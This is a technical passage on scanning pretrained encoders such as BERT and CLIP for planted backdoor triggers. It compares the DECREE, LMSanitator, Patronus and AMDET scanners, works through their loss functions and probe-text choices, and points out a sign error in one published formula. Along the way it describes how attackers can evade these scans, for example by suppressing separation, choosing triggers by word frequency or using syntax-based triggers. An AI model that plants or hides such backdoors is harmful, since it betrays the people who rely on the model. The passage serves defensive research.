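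The workaround also makes the result depend on which task the defender picks. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in an image encoder, tying a trigger to a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They trained three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with two label-based methods, Neural Cleanse and ABS.

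| Classifier's task | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners found the backdoor only in the task that contained the attacker's target. Feng and colleagues conclude that a defender would have to know that task in advance. But they also report that a trigger with an SVHN target worked on 99.9% of inputs to an STL-10 classifier, so the scanners may have missed a working backdoor.

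With POR, any output layer gives each target vector some label, so the backdoor always has some effect, but several target vectors can share a label. A scan that keeps one candidate per label therefore returns at most two candidates from a two-label classifier, even if the encoder has six triggers.

### DECREE, and what changes with text

Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, searches an image encoder for a trigger without labels or a classifier. It relies on an effect they measured with 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. Stamping the attacker's trigger on all the images raised the average cosine similarity between their outputs from 0.22 to only 0.29 in a clean encoder, but from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one. A defender can therefore look for a patch that gives unrelated images nearly the same output.

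DECREE optimises a pattern of pixels together with a mask m, which sets how much of each original pixel the pattern replaces. Writing x′ for an image with the patch applied, it solves

$$\min\;\|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\cos\big(f(x'_i),\,f(x'_j)\big)>0.99$$

The paper's formula defines the mask the other way round, as the share of each pixel that survives. Taken literally, it would make the patch as large as possible, but the description makes clear that DECREE looks for a small one. A patch that covers the whole picture makes all images identical and brings the cosine to 1 in any encoder, so the constraint can always be met. DECREE therefore uses patch size to tell backdoored encoders from clean ones, and flags an encoder when a patch under a tenth of the maximum size is enough to meet the constraint.

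Feng and colleagues tested their method on 444 encoders. It detected 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. It took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder, because it optimises one patch instead of one per label. The label-based scanners took 2 to 10 minutes, plus more than an hour to train a classifier. All three misses came from attacks that tied the trigger to several captions at once, and they suggest that this spreads out the triggered outputs. They also tested an attacker who trains the encoder to keep triggered outputs apart. This raised the patch size to 0.14 and evaded detection, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

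DECREE does not handle text triggers because, according to Feng and colleagues, words are discrete. Any pixel values within range form a valid image, so an image search needs no relaxation.

Text also has no equivalent of the patch size on which DECREE bases its decision, so a text scan needs another criterion. A text trigger is one to three tokens long, and a scan that fixes the length at three will return three tokens from every encoder. The defender could search for the shortest sequence that works, but BERT's vocabulary gives 30,522 candidates of one token and about 28 trillion of three. The outputs also have less room to become more similar, because unrelated sentences in BERT already have a similarity of 0.64 by Zhao and colleagues' measurement, compared with 0.22 for Feng and colleagues' images.

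### Shift, concentration and separation

That criterion is how far the candidate moves the output. Let f(x) be the output vector the scan reads, such as the CLS vector, and let x and x′ be different sentences from the probe text, the clean sentences into which the scan inserts candidates. For candidates t and u,

$$\text{shift}(t)=1-\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\cos\big(f(x\oplus t),\,f(x)\big)$$

$$\text{concentration}(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\neq x'}\,\cos\big(f(x\oplus t),\,f(x'\oplus t)\big)$$

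$$\text{separation}(t,u)=1-\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\cos\big(f(x\oplus t),\,f(x\oplus u)\big)$$

Shift is 0 if the candidate leaves the direction of every output unchanged, 1 if it turns every output by 90 degrees, and 2 if it reverses every output. Concentration reaches 1 when the outputs for all sentences point in the same direction. Separation compares the outputs for two candidates on the same scale as shift. None of these quantities uses a label or a target vector.

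Wei and colleagues observed both shift and concentration in a BERT model with a POR backdoor. They inserted the triggers and 200 random words into one film review, and the outputs for the triggers lay far from all the others. This test is stricter than comparing a triggered sentence with the bare one because it controls for the effect of inserting any word. They then inserted the same trigger into 200 different reviews, and the outputs, which had been scattered, moved to nearly the same point.

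Zhao and colleagues' cosines quantify these effects. The shift was 0.03 in the clean BERT and 0.92 in the backdoored one, and the concentration was 0.65 and 0.99, respectively. The simplest combined score is their sum, 0.68 for the clean encoder and 1.91 for the backdoored one.

The gap compares one known trigger's scores in two encoders, so it may overstate how well a scan would separate them. A scan keeps the best candidate it finds, and in a clean encoder that candidate can score far higher than the attacker's trigger would. The last two rows of the table show hypothetical candidates that do well on only one of the terms.

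| Case | Shift | Concentration | Sum | Shift × rise in concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the clean encoder | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Trigger in the backdoored encoder | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.91 | 0.28 |
| Candidate that scatters the outputs | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Candidate that moves all outputs to their average | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

The scattering candidate moves each sentence as far as the real trigger does, but to a different place, so the outputs are no more alike than those of clean sentences (0.69 in the backdoored encoder). An attacker therefore could not use such a candidate to force a chosen result. Wei and colleagues found this case in clean models, where their search sometimes increased the distance from the original outputs while the outputs remained as varied as before.

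The averaging candidate is the opposite case. If the outputs are scaled to length 1 and their average pairwise cosine is 0.69, their mean vector has a length of about √0.69 = 0.83, which is also the average cosine between an output and the direction of the mean. A candidate that sends every sentence to that direction would therefore reach a concentration of 1 with a shift of only 0.17. A long, harmless insertion could have a similar effect. If the scan adds the same fifty words to five-word sentences, the resulting texts are mostly identical, so their outputs will probably be similar in any encoder.

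The sum puts the scattering candidate closer to the backdoor than to the clean encoder. Multiplying shift by the rise in concentration over clean sentences (last column) ranks the cases much better. But the product works poorly as a search objective, because most starting candidates have little shift and little rise in concentration, and when both factors are close to zero, a small improvement in either hardly changes their product. A sensible approach is to search with a sum, which has a useful slope from the start, and then require each candidate to pass separate checks on shift and concentration. Both Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues make separate checks after the search.

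Separation matters when a scan looks for several triggers at once, because without it all the candidates might converge on the trigger that is easiest to find. In the clean BERT, a trigger turned the output by about 14 degrees, so a sentence's outputs with two different triggers would typically be within 28 degrees of each other, a cosine of at least 0.89. By contrast, the six target vectors of BToP have an average pairwise cosine of −0.2.

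The separation term can also work against the defender. Neighbouring target vectors in POR-1's main configuration have a cosine of 0.75, so once one candidate has found a target vector, a strong separation term would push other candidates away from that vector's neighbours. Attackers can exploit this by bringing target vectors closer together. Zhao and colleagues trained backdoors to suppress shift, concentration or separation. Only the version that suppressed separation kept a high attack success rate, and only with POR. The attack itself depends on shift and concentration, so an attacker has less freedom to suppress those.

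### Evidence from CLIP's text encoder

In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing one term from the objective of a label-free text search. Their method, AMDET, scans the text encoders of CLIP and similar models, which map captions and images into a shared space. It inserts one freely optimised vector after the start token of each sentence and minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first, the shift term, is the cosine similarity between the sentence's outputs with and without the vector. The second rewards assimilation, meaning high similarity among the token vectors within a sentence. The third rewards differences between the outputs of the suspect encoder and those of an "anchor", a related model that the defender assumes to be clean.

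An assimilation term replaces the concentration term and instead measures how similar the positions within a sentence are to each other. Wang and colleagues found that in backdoored CLIP-type encoders the trigger draws most of the attention, so every position in the sentence takes on its content. The average cosine similarity between positions was typically about 0.8. This term might well miss a POR backdoor, because POR changes only the CLS output.

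The ablation used CLIP. Recall is the share of backdoored encoders that the scan flagged, and precision is the share of flagged encoders that were backdoored.

| Terms in the objective | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 75.7% | 97.3% |
| Without shift | 55.8% | 100% |
| Without assimilation | 65.4% | 48.6% |
| Without the anchor | 50.0% | 0% |

Dropping assimilation made the scan miss half of the backdoors, while dropping shift mainly produced false alarms. If the test set had equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, as the main experiment did, the share of clean encoders flagged rose from about 31% to 79% without the shift term. How much weight shift had in the full objective is unclear, since the paper gives it as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another. (The 50% precision in the last row can't be right for a scan that found nothing.)

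The last row also shows that AMDET's success depends on more than the encoder's own outputs. It needs no labels, but it needs a clean model related to the suspect one, which many defenders won't have.

Wang and colleagues searched OpenAI's official CLIP encoder, which they treat as clean, and found vectors that both shifted and assimilated the outputs. An image generator given such a vector produced almost the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. They compare these vectors to universal adversarial perturbations, small changes that disrupt a model on nearly any input. A low loss therefore does not prove there is a backdoor in a label-free search either, at least when the candidate is a free vector that need not match any token.

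### Four ways to write the loss

Squared distance and cosine are the obvious ways to write shift, and they are closely related:

$$\|a-b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,\|a\|\,\|b\|\cos(a,b)$$

The squared distance between two vectors of the same length r is 2r²(1 − cos), so maximising it also minimises their cosine similarity. The two objectives differ when a candidate changes the output's length. Doubling a vector a leaves its cosine with the original at 1 but puts it at a squared distance of ‖a‖². A search that uses squared distance, as LMSanitator's does for shift, can therefore lower its loss by lengthening the output vector without changing its direction. Cosine prevents this but ignores length, which can be informative because POR trains the output towards a specific vector of +1s and −1s. In BERT-base, that vector has a length of √768, or about 27.7.

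Both forms of the shift term keep rewarding lower cosines below 0. The real trigger in Zhao and colleagues' encoder left a cosine of 0.08, so an adversarial candidate that reached −0.5 would score better on shift. Capping the term once the cosine falls to about 0 would remove most of that advantage.

The search can measure concentration by average pairwise cosine, as DECREE does, or by batch entropy, as LMSanitator does. Batch entropy is calculated from the values that one of the output's 768 numbers takes across the sentences in a batch. These values are converted into positive shares that add up to 1, for instance with a softmax, and the batch entropy is the Shannon entropy of the shares, −Σ p log p. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, which happens when every sentence has the same value. For two sentences with values of 1 and 1, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69.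 With values of 1 and −1, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12 and the entropy falls to 0.37. The search therefore maximises entropy to make the outputs more alike.

For small differences, the entropy of a softmax over B values is approximately

$$H\approx\log B-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}$$

where Var is the variance of the values across the batch. Since the average squared difference between two independently drawn values is twice their variance, batch entropy is close to being squared distance in another form. It avoids comparing every pair of sentences. Its maximum depends on the batch size (3.47 for 32 sentences), however, so a cut-off chosen for one batch size does not carry over to another.

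The InfoNCE loss, a standard contrastive loss, covers all three terms at once. Zhao and colleagues use it to search for n triggers together, with the same n + 1 groups as Du and colleagues' UOR attack (the clean sentences, and the sentences with each candidate). The attacker adjusts the encoder's weights, while the defender keeps them fixed and changes the candidates. With v_i for the output of text i, scaled to length 1, and P(i) for the other texts in its group, the loss is

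$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot v_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(v_i\cdot v_a/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The numerator grows with concentration, which is how similar the outputs are for texts with the same candidate. The denominator also includes the clean texts and the texts with other candidates, so the loss falls as a candidate's outputs move away from both.

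The measured cosines show the size of the effect. Take two sentences and one candidate, and consider the loss for the first sentence with the candidate inserted. In the clean encoder its cosine is 0.65 with the other triggered sentence and 0.97 with its own clean version. Assume 0.64 for the other clean sentence, the usual level for unrelated text. In the backdoored encoder the corresponding values are 0.99, 0.08 and, by assumption, 0.08 again. Then

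$$\text{clean:}\quad -\log\frac{e^{1.30}}{e^{1.30}+e^{1.94}+e^{1.28}}=1.36$$

$$\text{backdoored:}\quad -\log\frac{e^{1.98}}{e^{1.98}+e^{0.16}+e^{0.16}}=0.28$$

If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3, or 1.10. The clean encoder's loss is higher because a sentence with a harmless word added is still most similar to the original sentence.

### The signs in Patronus's formula

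InfoNCE appears in the appendix of Zhao and colleagues' paper. The main text introduces the objective of Patronus, their method, through a different formula:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{DS}\cdot\mathcal{L}_{IC}}{\mathcal{L}_{IR}}$$

They call the three parts distances, but define each as a product of raw cosines. 𝓛_DS multiplies the cosines between triggered and clean versions of a sentence. 𝓛_IC multiplies those between different sentences with the same trigger, and 𝓛_IR multiplies those between versions of the same sentence with different triggers. The search is supposed to minimise 𝓛.

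For positive cosines, minimising 𝓛 pushes 𝓛_DS in the right direction, because a low 𝓛_DS means that the triggers move the outputs. It pushes the other two terms in the wrong direction, since it favours a low 𝓛_IC, which means that the outputs are scattered, and a high 𝓛_IR, which means that different candidates have the same effect.

Suppose there are two candidates and one pair of sentences. If both candidates are real triggers, each with a before-and-after cosine of 0.08 and a concentration of 0.99, and the cosine between them is 0.1, the loss is 0.08² × 0.99² / 0.1, or 0.063. If both are useless, with the same before-and-after cosine, the concentration of ordinary text (0.65) and a cosine of 0.9 between them, the loss is 0.08² × 0.65² / 0.9, or 0.003. The search would select the useless pair because its loss is about twenty times lower.

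Replacing each cosine with a true distance, 1 − cos, doesn't fix the formula, because concentration and separation then have the right signs but minimising the loss discourages shift. With raw cosines, the correct arrangement would be 𝓛_DS · 𝓛_IR / 𝓛_IC. Even that fails when target vectors are orthogonal or opposite, because a zero factor makes the loss zero regardless of the other factors, and a negative factor reverses its sign.

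The InfoNCE loss avoids these faults because its exponentials keep every term positive. Zhao and colleagues use this loss when they describe the full search procedure, so the error probably affects only the presentation, not their results. But a defender who implements the method from the main text alone would optimize the wrong objective.

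## Choosing the probe text, the insertion point and the output to read

Shift, concentration and separation are all averages over the probe text, so the choice of sentences limits how well a scan can measure them. The outputs for the unaltered sentences provide the baseline for shift. The sentences must vary for concentration to be visible, because a real trigger removes that variety from the outputs. A label-based scan depends less on its text because the label sets the goal, and Shen and colleagues needed only 20 labelled sentences for DBS.

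### Why the sentences must differ

Suppose a defender probes an encoder with "The film was slow.", "The film was dull." and "The film was long." The sentences differ by one word, so their outputs will be nearly the same before the scan inserts anything. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.97 between a sentence and the same sentence with a word added, and the second row of the table assumes the same cosine between the outputs for these three sentences. The first row gives Zhao and colleagues' measurements on varied text. The last figure in that row comes from the backdoored encoder, and the others come from the clean one.

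| Probe text | Bare sentences | With a harmless word | With a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Nearly identical | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, the scan would reject the harmless word on varied text but accept it, and almost any other word, on the nearly identical sentences. The concentration check also rejects adversarial candidates that scatter the outputs on varied text, but on nearly identical sentences such a candidate has nearly the same effect each time, so it passes both checks and makes a clean encoder look backdoored.

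Short sentences cause a similar problem. LMSanitator inserts seven trainable vectors. Wei and colleagues chose that length to cover triggers of up to three words, since most words take one to three tokens. The seven vectors make up 58% of the text when added to the five tokens of "The film was slow.", but only 19% when added to 30 tokens.

### How much text, and from where

Wei and colleagues feed their 2,000 WikiText sentences to the encoder in batches of 32, which gives 496 sentence pairs to compare per batch. Patronus uses batches of 16 and searches for eight triggers at once by default. If a batch is split among the eight candidates and the clean text, each group has fewer than two sentences on average, too few to measure concentration. Patronus avoids this by accumulating outputs over several batches before computing the loss. Unlabelled text costs almost nothing, so computing time is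 the main limit on how much a defender can use.

DBS assumes that the defender holds part of the classifier's own dataset. A bare encoder comes with no such dataset, and the defender doesn't know what text the attacker used. Most published tests are easier than real use in this respect. For example, Wei and colleagues planted the POR and BToP backdoors with sentences from WikiText, which was also the source of their probe text. They used a different corpus, BookCorpus, only for NeuBA.

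Zhao and colleagues tested a change of corpus by running Patronus on backdoored BERT and XLNet encoders, first with WikiText, which the attacks had also used, and then with CC-News, a collection of news articles. Recall here is the share of planted triggers that the search found.

| Attack | Recall, WikiText | Recall, CC-News | Hours, WikiText | Hours, CC-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 91.67% | 83.33% | 0.177 | 0.248 |
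| POR-1 | 87.50% | 83.33% | 0.177 | 0.252 |
| POR-2 | 83.33% | 87.50% | 0.173 | 0.246 |

The recall figures are all multiples of 1/24, so the changes amount to two fewer triggers found for NeuBA, one fewer for POR-1 and one more for POR-2. (The list of test models implies only 12 triggers for NeuBA, in which case the search found only one fewer.) These counts are too small to show whether the corpus has a small effect, but they make a large effect unlikely. The search took about 40% longer on CC-News, perhaps because the news passages were longer.

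The paper's description of the experiments refers to WikiText-103, but its results refer to the much smaller WikiText-2. Both consist of Wikipedia articles, so the comparison between encyclopaedia and news text still holds. However, encyclopaedia and news text are both edited English prose, so the result may not apply to clinical notes or source code, which matters if the attacker presents the encoder as a specialist model.

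### When the probe text already contains the trigger

If a clean sentence happens to contain the trigger, its output already lies near the target vector, and inserting the trigger again hardly moves it. If a share q of the probe sentences contain the trigger, the average shift in Zhao and colleagues' backdoored encoder would fall from 0.92 to about 0.92 × (1 − q).

For most words q is tiny. If a word makes up a share p of all words and sentences are 25 words long, then roughly

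$$q=1-(1-p)^{25}$$

A word with a frequency of 0.001 would appear in about 49 of 2,000 sentences, and the shift would still be 0.90. "The" has a frequency of about 0.06, so it would appear in 79% of them and reduce the shift to 0.20. But an attacker could hardly use a word that common, because the encoder would then output the target vector for most ordinary text, which would ruin the model.

Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the word frequencies in the defender's text and picks triggers accordingly. They used POR to make 30 backdoored models for each encoder and frequency band, and measured the share that LMSanitator detected.

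| Encoder | Rare (below 0.0001) | Moderate | Frequent (above 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BERT-large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| BERT-base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Frequent words gave the attacker no clear advantage, but the test probably never produced much contamination. The attack failed to converge on frequent words alone, so Wei and colleagues combined them into phrases, which are far rarer than their individual words.

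LMSanitator did worst on rare words in RoBERTa-large, detecting 23 of 30 models, compared with 28 of 30 in each of the other two frequency bands. If the true detection rates were equal, a gap of five or more models would still occur about one time in seven. Wei and colleagues suggest that rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, far from where the search starts. The starting points fit this explanation. Each search run starts from seven consecutive vocabulary entries, 70 places after those of the previous run, so 30 runs reach only about entry 2,036 of some 50,000, and RoBERTa's vocabulary lists common entries first. The result matters despite the small sample because attackers usually choose rare triggers.

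Contamination can even help a defender. A word with a frequency of 0.0001 should appear in about five of 2,000 sentences. If that word is the trigger, those sentences will have almost identical outputs despite being unrelated, and the defender could spot them by comparing the outputs of the clean text before starting the search.

### Where to insert the candidate

An attacker usually wants the trigger to work anywhere in a text. Zhao and colleagues planted their backdoors by inserting the trigger three times into each training sentence, at random positions. After the embedding lookup, LMSanitator likewise inserts its trainable vectors at a random point in each sentence. The sentence "The film was slow." has six possible insertion points between the CLS and SEP tokens.

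Inserting the candidate at random positions also favours candidates that work across positions, as the attacker's trigger does. BERT adds a vector to each embedding that encodes its position in the sentence, so a candidate optimised in one fixed position may come to depend on it. Random insertion works poorly for a trigger that the attacker trained to work only at the start of a text, because most insertions would land elsewhere. PICCOLO searches once at the start and once at the end, which would cover that case but require a second search.

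The best insertion point also depends on the encoder's attention. In BERT and RoBERTa, every position attends to every other, so a candidate trigger can affect the CLS output from anywhere in the text. In CLIP's text encoder, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a candidate at the end of a caption leaves most of the outputs unchanged. Inserting the candidate directly after the start token, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

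The number of copies may also matter. If the attacker trained the encoder on sentences with three copies of the trigger, a single copy could have a weaker effect. Inserting the candidate several times would guard against this, but it also makes the sentences more alike, so the defender should compare the result with that of inserting a harmless word the same number of times.

### Which output to read

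A scan can easily miss a backdoor if it reads the wrong output. POR moves only the CLS output, so a scan that reads the other tokens' outputs will find almost no shift, even if it inserts the exact trigger.

Averaging all the outputs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the nine output vectors for "The film was cf slow." have the same length and the CLS output turns by 90 degrees. The average then shifts by only 0.008 if the original outputs all point the same way, and by 0.11 if they are at right angles to each other. The shift is smaller in longer sentences.

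BToP attacks the mask token's output, so the defender has to add a mask token to every probe sentence and read its output. The variant of POR for named entity recognition puts the target vector at every token position, so a scan for it should read the outputs at ordinary tokens.

The defender doesn't know which of these attacks to expect, so they should scan all three outputs, which roughly triples the computation and creates three chances of a false alarm on a clean encoder. Wei and colleagues tested each attack by reading the output it targets, so their detection rates, which differ between outputs, are for a defender who has chosen the right output.

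### Triggers that no insertion can reproduce

All of these choices assume that the trigger is a fixed piece of text. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors that respond to a sentence's style or structure instead. In one example, the attacker activates a syntax backdoor by rewriting "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Other sentences with the same structure can use entirely different words, so there is no single insertion to recover.

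Some phrases recur in text poisoned by Hidden Killer, a syntax attack. Zeng and colleagues took the 12 most common opening phrases from film reviews poisoned this way and tested them on ten backdoored BERT classifiers. "When you" opened 32% of the poisoned reviews but worked on only 41% of clean ones. "When you" and "if you" together worked on 63%, below PICCOLO's 90% cut-off.

A phrase like this might pass by chance, depending on which sentences are sampled. Zeng and colleagues consider a phrase that works on 60% of 400 sentences, from which the defender draws 20 at random. The probability that it works on at least 90% of the 20 is 0.003, and the probability that it works on at least 80% is 0.047. They conclude that DBS and PICCOLO can detect syntax backdoors only when the chosen sentences happen to favor detection. Shen and colleagues, however, reported an accuracy of 0.95 for DBS on Hidden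 Killer.

Their calculation doesn't explain DBS's accuracy of 0.95. With 20 backdoored and 20 benign models, that accuracy means DBS found at least 18 of the backdoors, far more than expected by chance at the calculated odds. The calculation also assumes that the phrase is fixed before the sentences are drawn, whereas DBS optimises ten tokens on the sampled sentences and can fit the tokens to them. Testing the recovered tokens on new text would show whether they work beyond that sample.

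A label-free scan would find such partial triggers even harder to detect. Suppose a phrase sends a share p of the sentences to the target vector and leaves the rest alone. Using Zhao and colleagues' cosines for the backdoored encoder, and assuming 0.08 between a triggered sentence and a different clean one, the concentration is

$$0.99\,p^2+2(0.08)\,p(1-p)+0.69\,(1-p)^2$$

At p = 0.41, the concentration is 0.45, lower than the 0.69 for clean text, because "when you" splits the outputs into two groups. Concentration exceeds the clean level only when a phrase works on more than 80% of sentences. A search that rewards concentration would therefore move away from "when you", even though the phrase partly activates the backdoor.

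*SynGhost* (2024) describes a task-agnostic attack that plants such backdoors in encoders. It uses several sentence structures as triggers and ties them to the encoder's outputs through contrastive learning. CLIBE can detect syntax backdoors in classifiers because it searches for small changes to the model's weights instead of its input, but it needs source and target labels. For a bare encoder, comparing its outputs on a large body of clean text may be more promising than inserting probe text, since some ordinary sentences will happen to have the trigger's structure.

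## Searching token space for trigger candidates

A label-free loss can score any candidate trigger, but the defender still has to find the best-scoring token among the 30,522 in BERT's vocabulary. Two kinds of search end with real tokens. DBS's relaxation starts from a blend of the whole vocabulary and lowers the temperature until one token remains at each position. Gradient-guided replacement keeps real tokens in the sentence throughout and uses the gradient to choose the next token to try. Patronus searches by replacement, and Zhao and colleagues tested it on hundreds of backdoored encoders. There seems to be no published test of DBS with a label-free loss, so the version described here combines parts that researchers have tested only separately.

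### A label-free loss inside DBS

DBS can use any loss that has a gradient with respect to the input embeddings, so the cross-entropy is easy to replace. Let v(w) stand for the mixed embeddings that the weights w produce at the current temperature. A simple label-free version of the search solves

$$\min_{w}\;\;1+\mathbb{E}_{x}\max\big(0,\;\cos(f(x\oplus v(w)),\,f(x))\big)-\mathbb{E}_{x\neq x'}\cos\big(f(x\oplus v(w)),\,f(x'\oplus v(w))\big)$$

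The second term falls as the shift grows, until the shift reaches a right angle. The third term is the concentration. Adding 1 makes the lowest possible loss 0. The softmax, the optimiser, and the cooling and reheating steps can stay the same as in DBS.

The loss bound that permits cooling needs a new value for encoders. In a classifier, the attacker trains the cross-entropy on triggered text to nearly zero, so Shen and colleagues can treat any larger loss as a sign that the search is in the wrong place. An encoder's attacker trains the output towards a target vector, and the angle between that vector and the clean outputs varies. Zhao and colleagues report the cosines for two triggers in a BERT with a POR-1 backdoor and for the candidates their search returned on a clean BERT. The table gives the new loss calculated from these cosines, along with the loss for the two hypothetical candidates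 used earlier to compare shift and concentration.

| Candidate | Cosine with the original output | Concentration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the clean encoder | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.32 |
| "smashwords", clean encoder | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Hypothetical: moves all outputs to their average | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hypothetical: scatters the outputs | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Trigger "xx", backdoored encoder | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
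| Trigger "ak", backdoored encoder | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The attacker planted both "xx" and "ak" as triggers in the same encoder, but the loss for "xx" is 0.17 higher. With a loss bound close to zero, the search would accept "ak" but reheat every time it reached "xx".

A defender could calibrate the bound on the suspect encoder by inserting a few hundred random tokens into the probe text, recording their losses, and setting the bound at about half the lowest loss. If that loss were close to the 1.14 of "smashwords", the bound would be about 0.6. The scattering candidate would pass this bound, which is acceptable because the bound only controls when to cool, and the defender can check shift and concentration separately afterward.

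Setting the bound too low is worse than setting it too high. The search would raise the temperature at every check and never save a candidate, so a backdoored encoder would look clean. If the bound were too high, the temperature would only fall, as in the version of DBS without backtracking, which missed more backdoors than the full method.

Searching without labels saves time because there is no loop over them, but the defender can no longer compare losses across labels. DBS relies on this comparison, assuming that the attacker's label has a far lower loss than the same model's other labels. A single search also returns only one candidate, while a typical poisoned encoder has several triggers. To look for others, the defender can remove the recovered tokens from the vocabulary by fixing their shares at zero, then restart the search. Penalising outputs that resemble those already found would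 be riskier, because it could hide neighbouring target vectors.

DBS's ten trigger positions are also too many, because such a long insertion raises concentration in any encoder. Three positions would cover most triggers and reduce the number of weights from 305,220 to 91,566. If the trigger is one token, the other two positions can end up with arbitrary tokens, so the defender should test each recovered token alone as well as in combination.

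We don't yet know whether this search would converge. Wei and colleagues doubt DBS because of PICCOLO's results through a classifier, but a loss computed on the encoder's own outputs has a different shape, so their doubts may not apply here. However, DBS works only if blends close to the trigger also have a low loss, and nobody has shown that this holds in a poisoned encoder. Blends could also cause false alarms early in the search, as free vectors can.

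### Scoring a swap with one gradient

Gradient-guided replacement avoids blends altogether. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed it to fool text classifiers by changing single characters, and it works equally well on tokens. Suppose a candidate currently holds token a, with embedding e_a, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope, estimates the loss after a swap to token b:

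$$\mathcal{L}(e_b)\approx\mathcal{L}(e_a)+(e_b-e_a)^{\top}g$$

The estimated change is therefore

$$\text{score}(a\to b)=(e_b-e_a)^{\top}g$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues derive the same quantity from one-hot inputs. The derivative of the loss with respect to entry b of a one-hot vector is e_b·g, so moving the 1 from entry a to entry b changes the loss by about e_b·g − e_a·g. They look for the swap that most increases a classifier's loss, whereas a trigger search looks for the swap that most decreases the loss. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) averages g over a batch so that one swap suits many sentences. The paper introduced UAT, the method that DBS outperformed.

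Testing every token in BERT's vocabulary exactly would take 30,522 forward passes for each sentence. Scoring them with the gradient g takes one forward and one backward pass, plus 30,522 dot products of 768-dimensional vectors. Those dot products require about 23 million multiplications, roughly a hundredth of the number BERT-base performs in one forward pass over a 30-token sentence.

A two-dimensional example shows how the score works and where it fails. Suppose the current token, "slow", has embedding (0, 0) and the trigger is a single token, "cf", at (1, 2). If the loss is the squared distance from the trigger, then at "slow" the loss is 5 and its gradient is (−2, −4).

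| Swap "slow" for | Embedding | Score | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | (1, 2) | −2 − 8 = −10 | −5 |
| "film" | (3, 3) | −6 − 12 = −18 | 0 |
| "tale" | (2, −1) | −4 + 4 = 0 | +5 |

The score correctly ranks "cf" above "tale", but it ranks "film" first, although swapping in "film" doesn't lower the loss. "Film" lies further along the downward slope, and a straight-line estimate doesn't account for the loss rising again beyond the trigger. The error in this example equals the squared length of the jump, so the score overrates distant tokens. If rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, as Wei and colleagues suggest, this bias may help a defender, because attackers favour rare triggers.

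The remedy is to use the score only to make a shortlist, then compute the actual loss for each token on it. In the example, a shortlist of two is enough to select "cf". *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (UAT) does this by keeping the top k candidates at each position. However, when Shen and colleagues compared UAT with DBS, they set k to 1, which accepts the top-scoring token without comparing alternatives. In their plot of UAT's loss on one backdoored question-answering model, the loss fluctuated instead of settling, which they attribute to the local approximation. A longer shortlist would have corrected some of the approximation's errors, so their comparison probably understates how well token replacement can work.

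Choosing several swaps that depend on one another calls for a beam search, which keeps the best few combinations after each swap, rather than a greedy search, which keeps only the best one. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam of 10 to attack a character-based news classifier. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong answer. A greedy search was less effective.

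### How Patronus updates eight candidates together

Patronus combines the HotFlip score with the InfoNCE loss. By default it looks for eight triggers at once, in rounds:

1. Choose eight tokens at random as the starting candidates.
2. Insert them into the probe text to form eight groups, and keep clean text as a ninth. Compute the InfoNCE loss and its gradient for each candidate.
3. Score the vocabulary and list the five best replacements for each candidate.
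4. Choose replacements by beam or greedy search.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been three updates.
6. Check each candidate's shift and concentration, remove the triggers that pass from the vocabulary, and start another round.

A revised version of the Patronus paper puts the InfoNCE loss in the main text and changes the summary formula to D_IC / (D_DS · D_IR), with the same subscripts as before. The signs are right if the terms are distances, but the accompanying inequalities are still written for similarities, so InfoNCE remains safer to implement.

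The beam search goes through the eight candidates in order. For the first, it starts with one combination of eight tokens, whose loss it computes, and tries five replacements. It keeps the best three combinations, counting the original as one of the options. For each of the remaining seven candidates, it tries five replacements in each of the three combinations. The number of loss evaluations per update is therefore at most

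$$1+5+7\times(3\times5)=111$$

The number can be lower because the algorithm skips any replacement that already appears in the combination. With six options for each candidate (five replacements or no change), an exhaustive search would evaluate 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) combinations.

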